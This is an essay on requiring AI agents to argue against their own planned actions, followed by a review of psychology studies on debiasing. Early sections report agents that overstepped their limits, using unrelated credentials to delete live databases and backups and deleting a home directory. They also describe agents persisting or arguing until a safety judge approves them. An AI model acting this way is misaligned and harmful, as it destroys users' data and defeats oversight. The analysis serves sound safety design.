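# Requiring AI agents to argue against their own actions before taking them

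## How a self-rebuttal check works

A self-rebuttal check requires an AI agent to argue against an action it plans to take, and allows the action only if the objections fail. An agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments, often with nobody watching each step. Psychology researchers had earlier tried a similar idea, asking people to list reasons why their own judgement might be wrong. The check is appealing for agents because they often cannot reverse a mistaken payment or restore a deleted record, whereas a chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in its next message.

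A fictional case shows what the check would have to do. A company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an agent to free some. The agent finds a 300-gigabyte database table named "invoices_old". The database log goes back 90 days, and in that time nobody has read the table or written to it. The agent concludes that the table is unused and plans to delete it. It does not know that the finance department reads the table once a year to prepare the accounts for the auditors.

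Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete stored data, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The backups were deleted too, although the hosting company later restored the data. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A language model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, but this one fairly describes the kind of failure that a self-rebuttal check should prevent.

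### From plan to action

The check begins when the agent proposes a specific action, such as "Delete the table invoices_old from the live server." A proposal like "Tidy up the database" is too vague to argue against.

Next, a person or a system has to decide whether the action is consequential, meaning that it is hard or impossible to undo, or that it affects people other than the user. The agent can measure the size of the tables without further checks because that meets neither condition, but deleting invoices_old meets both. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists more factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how probable and reversible it is, how many people it would reach and whether they consented. It also describes checking in more than a simple task needs as a fault, which is a reason not to require a self-rebuttal for every action.

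If the action is consequential, a critic writes objections, which are arguments that the agent should not take the action, or not in this form. A good critic might object to deleting the table because a 90-day log cannot rule out yearly use, or because "old" in the name may refer to the invoices, which the company may have to keep by law. The critic might also point out that the engineer asked for disk space and never agreed to lose any records.

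The agent then answers each objection with an argument or new facts. To find new facts, it could search the company's scheduled jobs for the table's name, or confirm that last night's backup contains the table and that a restore works. A judge decides whether each answer defeats its objection. If the agent responds to the point about yearly use by repeating that nobody has touched the table for 90 days, the objection stands because it already accounts for that.

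If every objection fails, the agent acts. Otherwise it can revise the plan, for instance by copying the table to cheaper storage before deleting it, or by deleting temporary files instead. A revised plan should go through the check again, since the revision may introduce a new danger. The agent can also ask a person, which makes most sense when the missing fact is something only a person knows, such as what the finance department intends to do in March. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) similarly told them to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

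### Two ways to pass

An agent can pass the check in two ways. One is an unopposed pass, in which the critic looks for objections and finds nothing serious. It might write only that the deletion could slow the server for a few minutes. An unopposed pass doesn't prove that the plan is safe. How strongly it supports the plan depends on how hard the critic looked and what information it had. A critic that can read the 90-day log but nothing about the finance department will not discover the yearly use, however long it thinks.

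In an answered pass, the critic raises a serious objection and the agent's reply satisfies the judge. Suppose the critic suggests that somebody may use the table less than once in 90 days, and the agent answers that a table still in use would have a more current name. That is a poor answer, but if the judge accepts it, the agent deletes the table. Here the search for objections worked, but the agent had the last word, so the pass is only as reliable as the judge's ability to tell a sound answer from a fluent one.

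A similar accident happened in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a script to delete temporary files left behind by other agents. The agent began an adversarial review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested. During the review, the software switched models twice on safety grounds, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. As Guillemot (2026) recounts in *Bad news*, that model found a real danger: a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, could lead the script to delete data outside the temporary folder. In response, the model wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to leave everything else untouched, then tested it on Guillemot's home directory. The safeguard failed and the script deleted the directory,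 though recovery tools could later piece together fragments of the files. This was not a full self-rebuttal check, because nobody had required the agent to rebut the objection before proceeding. It does show that responding to an objection can itself be a consequential action, which a check of only the original plan would miss.

The phrase "failed self-rebuttal" covers both kinds of pass, because in both the attempt to argue the agent out of its plan has failed. Anyone investigating an accident needs to know which kind occurred, because a bad unopposed pass calls for a better critic or wider access to information, while a bad answered pass calls for a stricter judge. A log that records only "passed" doesn't show which kind it was. The two kinds can also occur together, as when the agent soundly answers three objections but the critic misses the one that mattered.

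### Critic, judge, trigger and tries

Using the agent as its own critic takes the fewest resources. The agent has the most information about the plan, but it also retains any misreading that produced it. A fresh copy of the same model, started without the earlier conversation, is not committed to the plan, but it has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A different model may have different blind spots.

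The model that proposes an action and argues against it can also serve as the judge. In one baseline in *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a model proposes an action, then another prompt tells the same model to look for errors and return either an approval or a correction. *Think Before You Act* (2026) instead uses JevAct, a separate gate that checks an agent's proposals before they take effect. Ordinary code checks the facts on record, and a separate model answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, with a probability for each answer.

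The check also needs a rule for cases where the judge is unsure. JevAct's judge counts an answer as "no" only when it gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so an unsure judge lets the action through. Read strictly, a self-rebuttal check blocks the action in that case, because the agent may act only if the objections fail, and an objection hasn't failed if the judge is undecided about it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the company's coding agent. The judge, a model that approves actions, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. This is meant to stop the agent from persuading the judge. A self-rebuttal check cannot fully adopt this design because its judge has to read the agent's answers, which is where the agent would try to persuade it.

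The trigger can be a list of action types or the agent's own opinion of which actions are consequential. Claude Code's check uses a list. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without review, but shell commands, web requests and some other actions go to the judge. If the trigger is the agent's opinion, the agent can miss a consequential action. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, and if it took the data for test data, it would not have considered deleting them consequential, so the check would not have started.

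Finally, the designer has to decide how many tries to allow and what happens when they run out. With no limit, an agent can keep rewording its plan or its answers until one passes. The JevAct gate in *Think Before You Act* allows two revisions for an action that changes records, then lets the next proposal go ahead unchecked. That keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets the agent get past the check by persisting. Anthropic's Claude Code instead stops the agent and brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. For something like the database table, Claude Code's approach is safer.

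### Fixed rules and human approval

A fixed rule gives the same result whatever anyone argues. If the database software refuses every command to delete a table on the live server, the agent cannot delete invoices_old, but it also cannot delete tables that nobody needs. Rules work best where their authors can say in advance what must never happen. A self-rebuttal check is for the other cases, where the right decision depends on details that no rule-writer foresaw.

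An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a fixed rule in this sense. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune's *ai coding tool replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes a similar accident nine months earlier, in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In both cases, the restriction was stated but nothing enforced it. A self-rebuttal check that exists only in the prompt has the same weakness.

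Some proposals combine rules with reasoning. In another paper titled *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent forms an intention, retrieves the rules that apply, reasons about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, corrects itself or hands the decision to a person. The steps resemble those of a self-rebuttal check, except that the agent tests its plan against existing rules and doesn't have to think of a new reason why the plan might be bad. The loop also sends irreversible actions to a person even when they appear to comply with every rule.

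Human approval involves someone other than the agent, who may know about the auditors, but people may not read each request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so people may do better when their own data are at stake. Users also seem to review plans more carefully, since they reject 39% of them. A self-rebuttal check could help by sending people fewer requests, each with the unresolved objection attached. For example, a request to delete invoices_old could add that the agent cannot rule out that someone uses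 it once a year, which might prompt the user to call finance before approving.

### Terms from psychology and statistics

Much of the evidence on arguing against oneself comes from experiments on people, and a few terms recur in it. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a systematic error in judgement, such as a warning, a training course or a change in how a question is asked. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it too much weight. Overconfidence is being surer than one's record justifies, as when people who say they are 90% certain are right 70% of the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was.

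Researchers often report results as a standardised effect size, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. The commonest version, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve and a treatment has an effect size of 0.5, the average treated person scores higher than about 69% of untreated people.

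### The case for and the case against

The argument for the check is that writing a few paragraphs takes seconds and a little computing power, while recovering from a deleted table can take weeks. An agent that has just made a plan has been looking for ways to complete its task, and may never have looked for reasons not to do it. Often the decisive fact is in a scheduled job or a backup log, and the agent only needs a reason to look there. The objection can be useful even if it is wrong. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper about agents whose beliefs conflict with their own assessment of those beliefs, argues that a warning about one's own reasoning can justify postponing an irreversible action even when it does not justify a change of mind. The agent may still think that invoices_old is probably unused and have good reason to wait for the engineer's reply.

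Opponents of the check can reply that it relies on the source of the error to find the error. If the agent thinks the table is rubbish because it misunderstands how the company works, its objections and its answers to them will reflect the same misunderstanding. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* questions whether an agent that brings its beliefs into line with its own judgement of them must get better at correcting mistakes. The check also produces a page of objections and replies that looks like scrutiny, and people who read it may relax the controls that were actually protecting them. Making the critic harsher does not obviously help. Almost any action is open to some objection, so a critic that never runs out of objections will stop useful work, and the people who depend on that work will loosen the check or switch it off. A capable agent may also argue well enough to defeat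 a true objection.

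## Experiments on asking people to consider the opposite

Psychologists have tested versions of an instruction to argue against one's own judgement, which they call consider-the-opposite, since the late 1970s. The instruction closely resembles the objection step of a self-rebuttal check, but the experiments have no separate judge. Participants write down their objections and then decide for themselves how much they matter.

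### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers just chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength, which took about three minutes per question.

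Without the list of reasons, the 68 people in the analysis got 62.9% of the questions right but thought they had a 72.0% chance of being right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the list, they got 66.9% right and put their chances at 69.7%, which cut the overconfidence to 2.8 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant but the rise in correct answers was not, so the experiment gives good evidence that people became more realistic about their answers and only weak evidence that they chose better ones. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people called at least 90% certain, and an agent about to delete a database table is likely to be that certain.

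In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer before writing any reasons, which put them closer to the position of an agent with a plan. One group then wrote a reason supporting the answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Koriat and colleagues scored calibration as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. Writing one opposing reason improved the score from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of those unprompted.

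The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, but the change was not statistically significant. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve. It is therefore unclear whether a supporting reason weakens the effect of an opposing one. The researchers noticed that people who wrote both kinds often used the opposing reason merely to qualify the supporting one. An agent that writes its objections and its answers to them in one go could similarly raise only the objections it is ready to answer.

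People also found the task hard. Of the 66 volunteers who had to argue against their own answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it. This difficulty matters when the exercise backfires and makes people more certain.

In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) but had practically no correlation with the strength of the reasons against it. Having to write objections seems to have lowered confidence in general, but a strong objection lowered it no more than a weak one. This could be a problem for any check in which the agent judges itself. If an agent weighed objections in this way, the point about the auditors would count for no more than a complaint that the deletion might slow the server.

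### Trying harder and thinking differently

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reported two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of somebody's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did, which suggests that the request does more than make people try harder. People who already believe they are being fair may not know what to do differently when told to be fair. A line in an agent's prompt telling it to be careful has the same weakness.

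Research on anchoring supports the same conclusion. Anchoring means that people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the share of African nations in the United Nations was above or below a number apparently picked by a wheel of fortune, and then asked them to estimate the share. Estimates averaged 45% among people who saw 65% and 25% among those who saw 10%. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reviews evidence that neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning removes the effect.

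Another experiment tested consider-the-opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the job. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some participants that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told others 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one. Half of the participants listed arguments against the experimenter's figure before estimating the car's value themselves, and his figure influenced them less than it influenced the other half. The technique can therefore work on people who know their subject and can inspect what they are judging.

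Mussweiler and colleagues attribute anchoring to what comes to mind when people consider a number. Someone who wonders whether the average German car costs 40,000 marks will think of a Mercedes or a BMW, and those examples raise the estimate. Arguing against the number brings other facts to mind. They also recognised a more social explanation, that a mechanic may stay near a customer's figure out of politeness until somebody invites him to disagree.

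The content of the argument matters too. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people compared the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. A single reason removed the anchoring, but only if it went against the number. For invoices_old, the critic would have to challenge whatever misled the agent, such as the word "old" in the table's name. An objection about something else might not correct the mistake.

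### Explaining a different outcome

People tend to find an outcome more likely after explaining why it might happen. A premortem deliberately uses this effect by having people explain a failure that has not occurred. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether a second explanation would undo the effect, and whether it had to be for the opposite outcome.

In their first study, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. The researchers balanced the answers so that they showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other. All the students then rated the relationship from 1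 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

Students who explained only a negative link gave an average rating of 5.9, those who explained only a positive link gave 10.1, and a control group that explained nothing gave 8.2. Students who wrote two explanations averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they wrote. Explaining why risk-taking makes no difference worked as well as arguing for the opposite link. So instead of arguing that deleting the table would be a disaster, a critic may only need to give another plausible explanation for why nobody has touched it for 90 days. A later study in the same paper found that plausibility does matter.

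The evidence the students had read best supported a rating of 7. Two explanations brought their ratings back to about 8.5, close to the control group's. The exercise removed a bias that the experimenters had created a few minutes earlier, but not the students' existing belief that good firefighters take risks. An agent may make a mistake because it reasoned its way into a bad plan during the task, or because it learned a false assumption in training. This study gives reason for hope only about the first kind of mistake.

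### From a rating to a yes or no

Hirt and Markman compared three accounts of why a second explanation helps. In the account they favoured, people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they thought and go on to consider further possibilities. In the second, people become uncertain and move their answers towards the middle of the scale. In the third, they choose an answer between the two explanations they have just given.

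Their results fit the first account best. If the students had been averaging the two explanations, those who explained a negative link and no link would have given lower ratings than those who explained a positive link and no link, but they did not. If the students had just become uncertain, they would have reported less confidence, but they were as confident as everyone else. When they justified their ratings, they mentioned other relationships as often as the ones they had explained. However, the quiz results of 1980 look more like a general rise in uncertainty. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) still lists increased uncertainty as a suggested mechanism.

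The difference matters more for a self-rebuttal check than for a rating scale, because the check must end in a yes or a no. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that nobody needs invoices_old, and may delete the table only if it is still at least 90% sure after the objections.

If objections work by bringing new content to mind, the agent might think of the auditors, search the scheduled jobs and find the yearly report. It would then lose confidence in the deletion and keep the table. If the table really were unused, a thorough search would find nothing and the agent could delete it. The check would therefore stop bad plans more often than good ones, as long as the critic thinks of the right possibility.

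If objections only make the agent less certain, its confidence might fall to 80% whether the plan is good or bad. With a 90% threshold for acting, the check would then stop more bad plans and more good ones, and a designer could get the same result more simply by raising the threshold. With a 50% threshold, a modest loss of confidence would change no decisions. If the agent instead settles midway between its original view and the objection, an alarming objection will move it further than a mild one, even when the mild one is true.

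### A small effect on experienced buyers

A more recent experiment suggests how many decisions the exercise might change. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) analysed the answers of 406 people who had evaluated suppliers for nearly seven years on average. They read a description of a supplier's current performance, rated its cost, quality, service and delivery from 1 to 9, and said how likely they were to use the supplier again. Before this, some saw that the supplier had scored 8 for cost a year earlier, while others saw a score of 2. Some people in each group had to give two reasons why the old score was too high or too low.

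Among people who had seen the 8, those who gave reasons rated cost and quality slightly lower. They also put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68.2%, compared with 73.5% for those who didn't give reasons. Each of these effects had a *d* of about 0.3. Ratings of service and delivery did not change detectably, and Wong found no significant effect on people who had seen the 2.

This evidence is thin. The results for the high score pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. The contrast between the high and low scores is also less clear than it seems. Among people who had seen the 2, the exercise raised the likelihood of using the supplier again from 60.1% to 65.9%, slightly more than the shift in the high-score group that counted as a success.

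By a rough calculation, about 89 of 100 people who had seen the high score would rehire the supplier without the exercise, and 83 would with it. This assumes that everyone who puts the likelihood above 50% rehires the supplier, and that the answers follow a bell curve with the experiment's standard deviation of about 19 points. Changing six decisions in a hundred could be worthwhile if each change prevents a serious loss, but most people who would have rehired the supplier would still do so.

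### Writing objections and reading them

In all of these experiments, people had to think of the objections themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared this with giving people objections to read. Participants read about a supposed study showing that risk-taking firefighters do better at their jobs. The researchers then admitted they had made the study up. The comparison covers only the 251 of 366 participants who still leaned towards the study's conclusion.

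One group was given an example and had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion. Another group read three such arguments and was asked to consider them and think of more. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Participants rated their opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no relationship.

| Group | Before the false study | After the retraction | After the exercise | Effect against control (*d*) |
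|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.43 |
| Read supplied arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 1.36 |
| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | – |

People who wrote their own arguments moved less than halfway back to their original opinion, while those who read supplied arguments moved all the way back. A short text that explained the bias and warned against it worked about as well as writing arguments (*d* = 0.44). Siebert and Siebert's 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, found that supplied arguments also worked on a real question, whether remote work makes companies more productive, but it did not test self-written arguments again.

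The researchers suggest that some people didn't make the effort to write good arguments or couldn't think of any, though the researchers didn't measure either. Lack of effort may matter less for a language model, which can easily produce a page of objections. But an agent may also fail to think of the right argument, in which case a separate critic would help. Only experiments on models can show which explanation applies to them.

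The researchers measured success as a return to the original opinion, so the result doesn't show that supplied objections make people more accurate. Three well-written arguments might have moved people just as far even if the study had been genuine. In a self-rebuttal check, a persuasive critic could likewise convince the judge to reject a good plan.

Of the later experiments, this one also comes closest to repeating work from the 1980s. Craig Anderson introduced the exercise of writing arguments for the opposite conclusion in 1982, also with firefighters, and it reduced the bias again four decades later. The experiments with car experts and suppliers changed both the task and the bias, so they support the general idea but don't confirm the size of the effects that Koriat and colleagues found.

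### Training people in advance

A consider-the-opposite prompt is given while someone is making a particular decision, whereas training is given beforehand in the hope that people will remember it later. Studies of training are less relevant to self-rebuttal checks, which are a kind of prompt, but they do show how persistent some biases are.

In their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials of such teaching, with 10,941 participants. The pooled effect across 41 of them was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). (Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.) This small effect may be an overestimate, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias and there were some signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. In *Was Elon Right About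 Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, the reviewers write that confirmation bias proved "almost impossible to budge". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that agreed with them. Games worked better than lectures, and overconfidence responded to training with good feedback.

A study of professionals seems to contradict this. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of the experts who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for one European government. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Confirmation bias fell both in the 56 analysts with complete answers and in 116 master's students.

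The study had no untrained group, however, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. Participants filled in the second questionnaire straight after the session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Even after the training, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. They also considered themselves less biased than other people, but how biased they thought they were was unrelated to their scores. This suggests that a check that starts only when an agent doubts its own judgement may work poorly.

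There is some evidence that debiasing training can carry over to later decisions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) found that business students who had received it made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they spent less effort looking for evidence that confirmed their first idea.

Right and wrong answers are clearer in medicine. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies with 1,530 participants, more than half of them medical students. Eight studies found that diagnoses became more accurate, five found no improvement, and four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Almost all the studies used written cases, and none examined decisions about patients in a clinic. Six studies gave people a tool such as a checklist to use while making the diagnosis, which is closer to a self-rebuttal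 check than a lecture is. Four of the six reported better accuracy, but one of those four tested two checklists and only one improved accuracy.

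## When arguing the other side makes people more certain

Arguing against their own judgement can make people more confident in it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on hindsight bias, but journals later retracted other papers by the psychologist who ran them. Studies in which people argue against a persuasive message are closer to requiring an AI agent to argue against its own planned action.

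### How the losers could have won

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Either side could plausibly have won. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought well in the mountains, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. The researchers told some students that the British had won, told others that the Gurkhas had won, and did not tell the rest the result.

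In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had heard a result listed either 2 or 10 ways the losing side could have won, then estimated the probability of that outcome. Students asked for 2 ways put it at 44.7% on average, and those asked for 10 put it at 24.1%. Students who had not heard a result gave an average of 55.2%. Those asked for 10 ways listed only 6.7 on average, but they still listed the most and gave the losing side the smallest chance.

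This experiment had no group that knew the result but listed nothing, so it could not show whether the long list had increased hindsight bias or just failed to reduce it. A second experiment, with 79 students, added that group. This time the students estimated how likely they would have considered the actual result if nobody had told them who won.

| Group | Students | Judged probability of the result |
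|---|---|---|
| Did not hear the result | 19 | 48.3% |
| Heard the result, listed nothing | 20 | 58.2% |
| Heard the result, asked for 2 alternatives | 19 | 54.3% |
| Heard the result, asked for 10 alternatives | 21 | 68.0% |

Knowing the result raised the estimate from 48.3% to 58.2%, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Having to list 10 alternatives added about 10 more percentage points. It is unclear whether listing two alternatives reduced the bias or did nothing, because the estimate in that case, 54.3%, does not differ significantly from either 48.3% or 58.2%.

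### What people infer from difficulty

According to the researchers, this happens because people draw conclusions from how hard the task feels. Someone who gets stuck after thinking of six ways the Gurkhas could have won may reason that if there were many more, they would come to mind easily. Students asked for 10 alternatives rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for 2. The harder they found it, the more likely they judged the actual result to have been (a correlation of 0.78).

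In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz and others asked people to recall either 6 or 12 times they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect.

*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) cites an experiment in which some people wrote arguments and others only read them. A long list influenced the readers more than a short one did, but influenced the writers less. This counts against the explanation that the later items on a long list are weaker. Difficulty also seemed to matter when the length of the list stayed the same. In Sanna, Schwarz and Small's *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes, as people do when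 concentrating, judged the known outcome more likely.

How people explain the difficulty of listing alternatives also matters. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people to list 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom it tended to reduce the bias.

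In the invoices_old case, that exception suggests requiring the critic to list what it could not look at. If the agent can think of few reasons to keep the table, the table may be useless, or the agent may never have seen the finance department's files. The list makes the second possibility harder to overlook.

### Failing to attack a view and succeeding in defending one

In research on resistance to persuasion, people argue against a message, and researchers then measure both their beliefs and how certain they are. Two of these studies match the two ways an agent can pass a self-rebuttal check.

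In Rucker and Petty (2004), people who tried and failed to counter a strong message were persuaded by it, and they held their new view more firmly than people who had changed their minds without trying to argue back. An agent that looks for objections to its plan and finds none may likewise end up more certain of the plan than if it had never looked. Some extra confidence is reasonable after a thorough search, but an agent that searched badly could gain just as much. The parallel is imperfect because the people in the experiment were arguing against somebody else's message, and an agent may not try as hard when arguing against its own plan.

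An agent that answers the objections to its planned action is more like the people in Tormala and Petty's *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), who argued against a message that contradicted a view they already held. The researchers had first described the message's arguments as either strong or weak. People who resisted the message became more certain of their view, but only if they believed its arguments were strong and noticed that they had resisted them. In *Source Credibility and Attitude Certainty*, a later paper on the same effect, certainty rose only when the message came from an expert. If agents behave the same way, answering a serious objection from a trusted critic would raise their confidence more than answering a trivial one, whether or not the answer was sound.

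*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) suggests that the arguments themselves may matter little. In its first experiment, 241 students who supported drug testing for people on welfare read the same three arguments against it. The researchers told half of them that these were the strongest arguments available and the other half that they were the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts, which a computer appeared to analyse. Everyone got 9 out of 10, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion.

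Among students who thought they had refuted the message, those who believed the arguments were strong averaged 7.0 on a 9-point certainty scale, and those who believed the arguments were weak averaged 6.1 (*d* = 0.53). Among those who thought they had supported their own opinion, labeling the arguments strong or weak made no significant difference. The experiment had no group without a label or a score, so it cannot show whether beating a "strong" attack raised certainty or beating a "weak" one lowered it.

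A second experiment, with 287 students and a different topic, found the same pattern and also measured willingness to act on an opinion, for example by signing a petition. Students who thought they had refuted strong arguments averaged 6.6 out of 9, compared with 5.8 for those who thought the arguments were weak. The reported effect on certainty was again 0.53, but the printed averages give an effect of only about 0.34.

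In a self-rebuttal check, the judge's verdict could have the same effect as the fake score. An agent that learns it has defeated a serious objection to deleting invoices_old may be more likely to delete orders_old and customers_old, even though the answer that satisfied the judge was only about invoices. A judge can reduce this risk by approving one action at a time and not telling the agent how well it argued.

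### How reliable the evidence is

The hindsight experiments had only about 20 students in each group, yet they found large effects. The difference between listing 2 and 10 alternatives corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2 in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 effect sizes from 142 papers and found an average equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5. If the true effect were that size, an experiment with 20 people per group would find a significant difference only about a third of the time, and two such experiments would both succeed about one time in nine.

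A more serious reason for doubt is that Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned his data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that journals had retracted eight of his papers by January 2013. One of them, like the hindsight experiments, was about feelings of ease in judgements of the past. Retraction Watch's *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012) reports the retraction of a 2003 paper, so the problem dates back to the period of the hindsight experiments. Sanna said that the retracted papers' data were invalid and that his co-authors were not responsible. The University of North Carolina, where he had done the work, investigated but did not publish its findings.

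The paper on the Gurkha war had not been retracted when the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined Sanna's remaining work in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a harshly worded post on the Replication Index blog. Weingarten and Hutchinson's analysis included nine effects from that work, all larger than one standard deviation. Schimmack calculated that the difference between these effects and other researchers' results was very unlikely to be due to chance, and argued that nobody should cite the papers as evidence. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the Gurkha paper, replied that he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments but saw no reason to expect the pattern to fail. He wrote that effect sizes depend on the topic and on how much people know about it. That is a fair point about any single study, but it does not explain why Sanna's effects were so consistently large.

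In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate a related 2004 study by Sanna and Schwarz, in which students who listed reasons they might do badly in an exam became less overconfident. The replication attempt was a conference poster and tested whether listing reasons helps, so it provides little evidence on whether a long list does harm.

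Studies other than Sanna's also support the wider ease-of-retrieval effect. In *Forming judgments of attitude certainty, intensity, and importance*, Haddock, Rothman, Reber and Schwarz asked people for 3 or 7 arguments about doctor-assisted suicide. People held their opinion more confidently after giving 3 supporting arguments than after giving 7. However, Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful results, could account for up to a third of the average effect. Schimmack thinks it could account for the whole effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) points out that the only registered replication, which committed to its methods in advance, did not support the effect.

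*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025), a more recent paper, also found no effect in two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. In the first, people saw fictional brand logos alongside positive and negative words, then recalled either one or four of the words before rating each brand. Recalling one word felt easier, but the difference in ease did not affect the ratings. This is weak evidence about long lists of objections, because the task tested memory and even people who recalled only one word found it hard, rating it 2.7 on average on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

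Long lists of objections may therefore make people more certain, but the evidence is poor. The studies of resistance to persuasion are more credible because the 2023 experiments found a similar pattern two decades after Tormala and Petty. Those experiments measured how certain students said they felt about policy questions with no agreed answer, so they cannot show whether the extra certainty made anyone more likely to be wrong.

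### Whether language models might do the same

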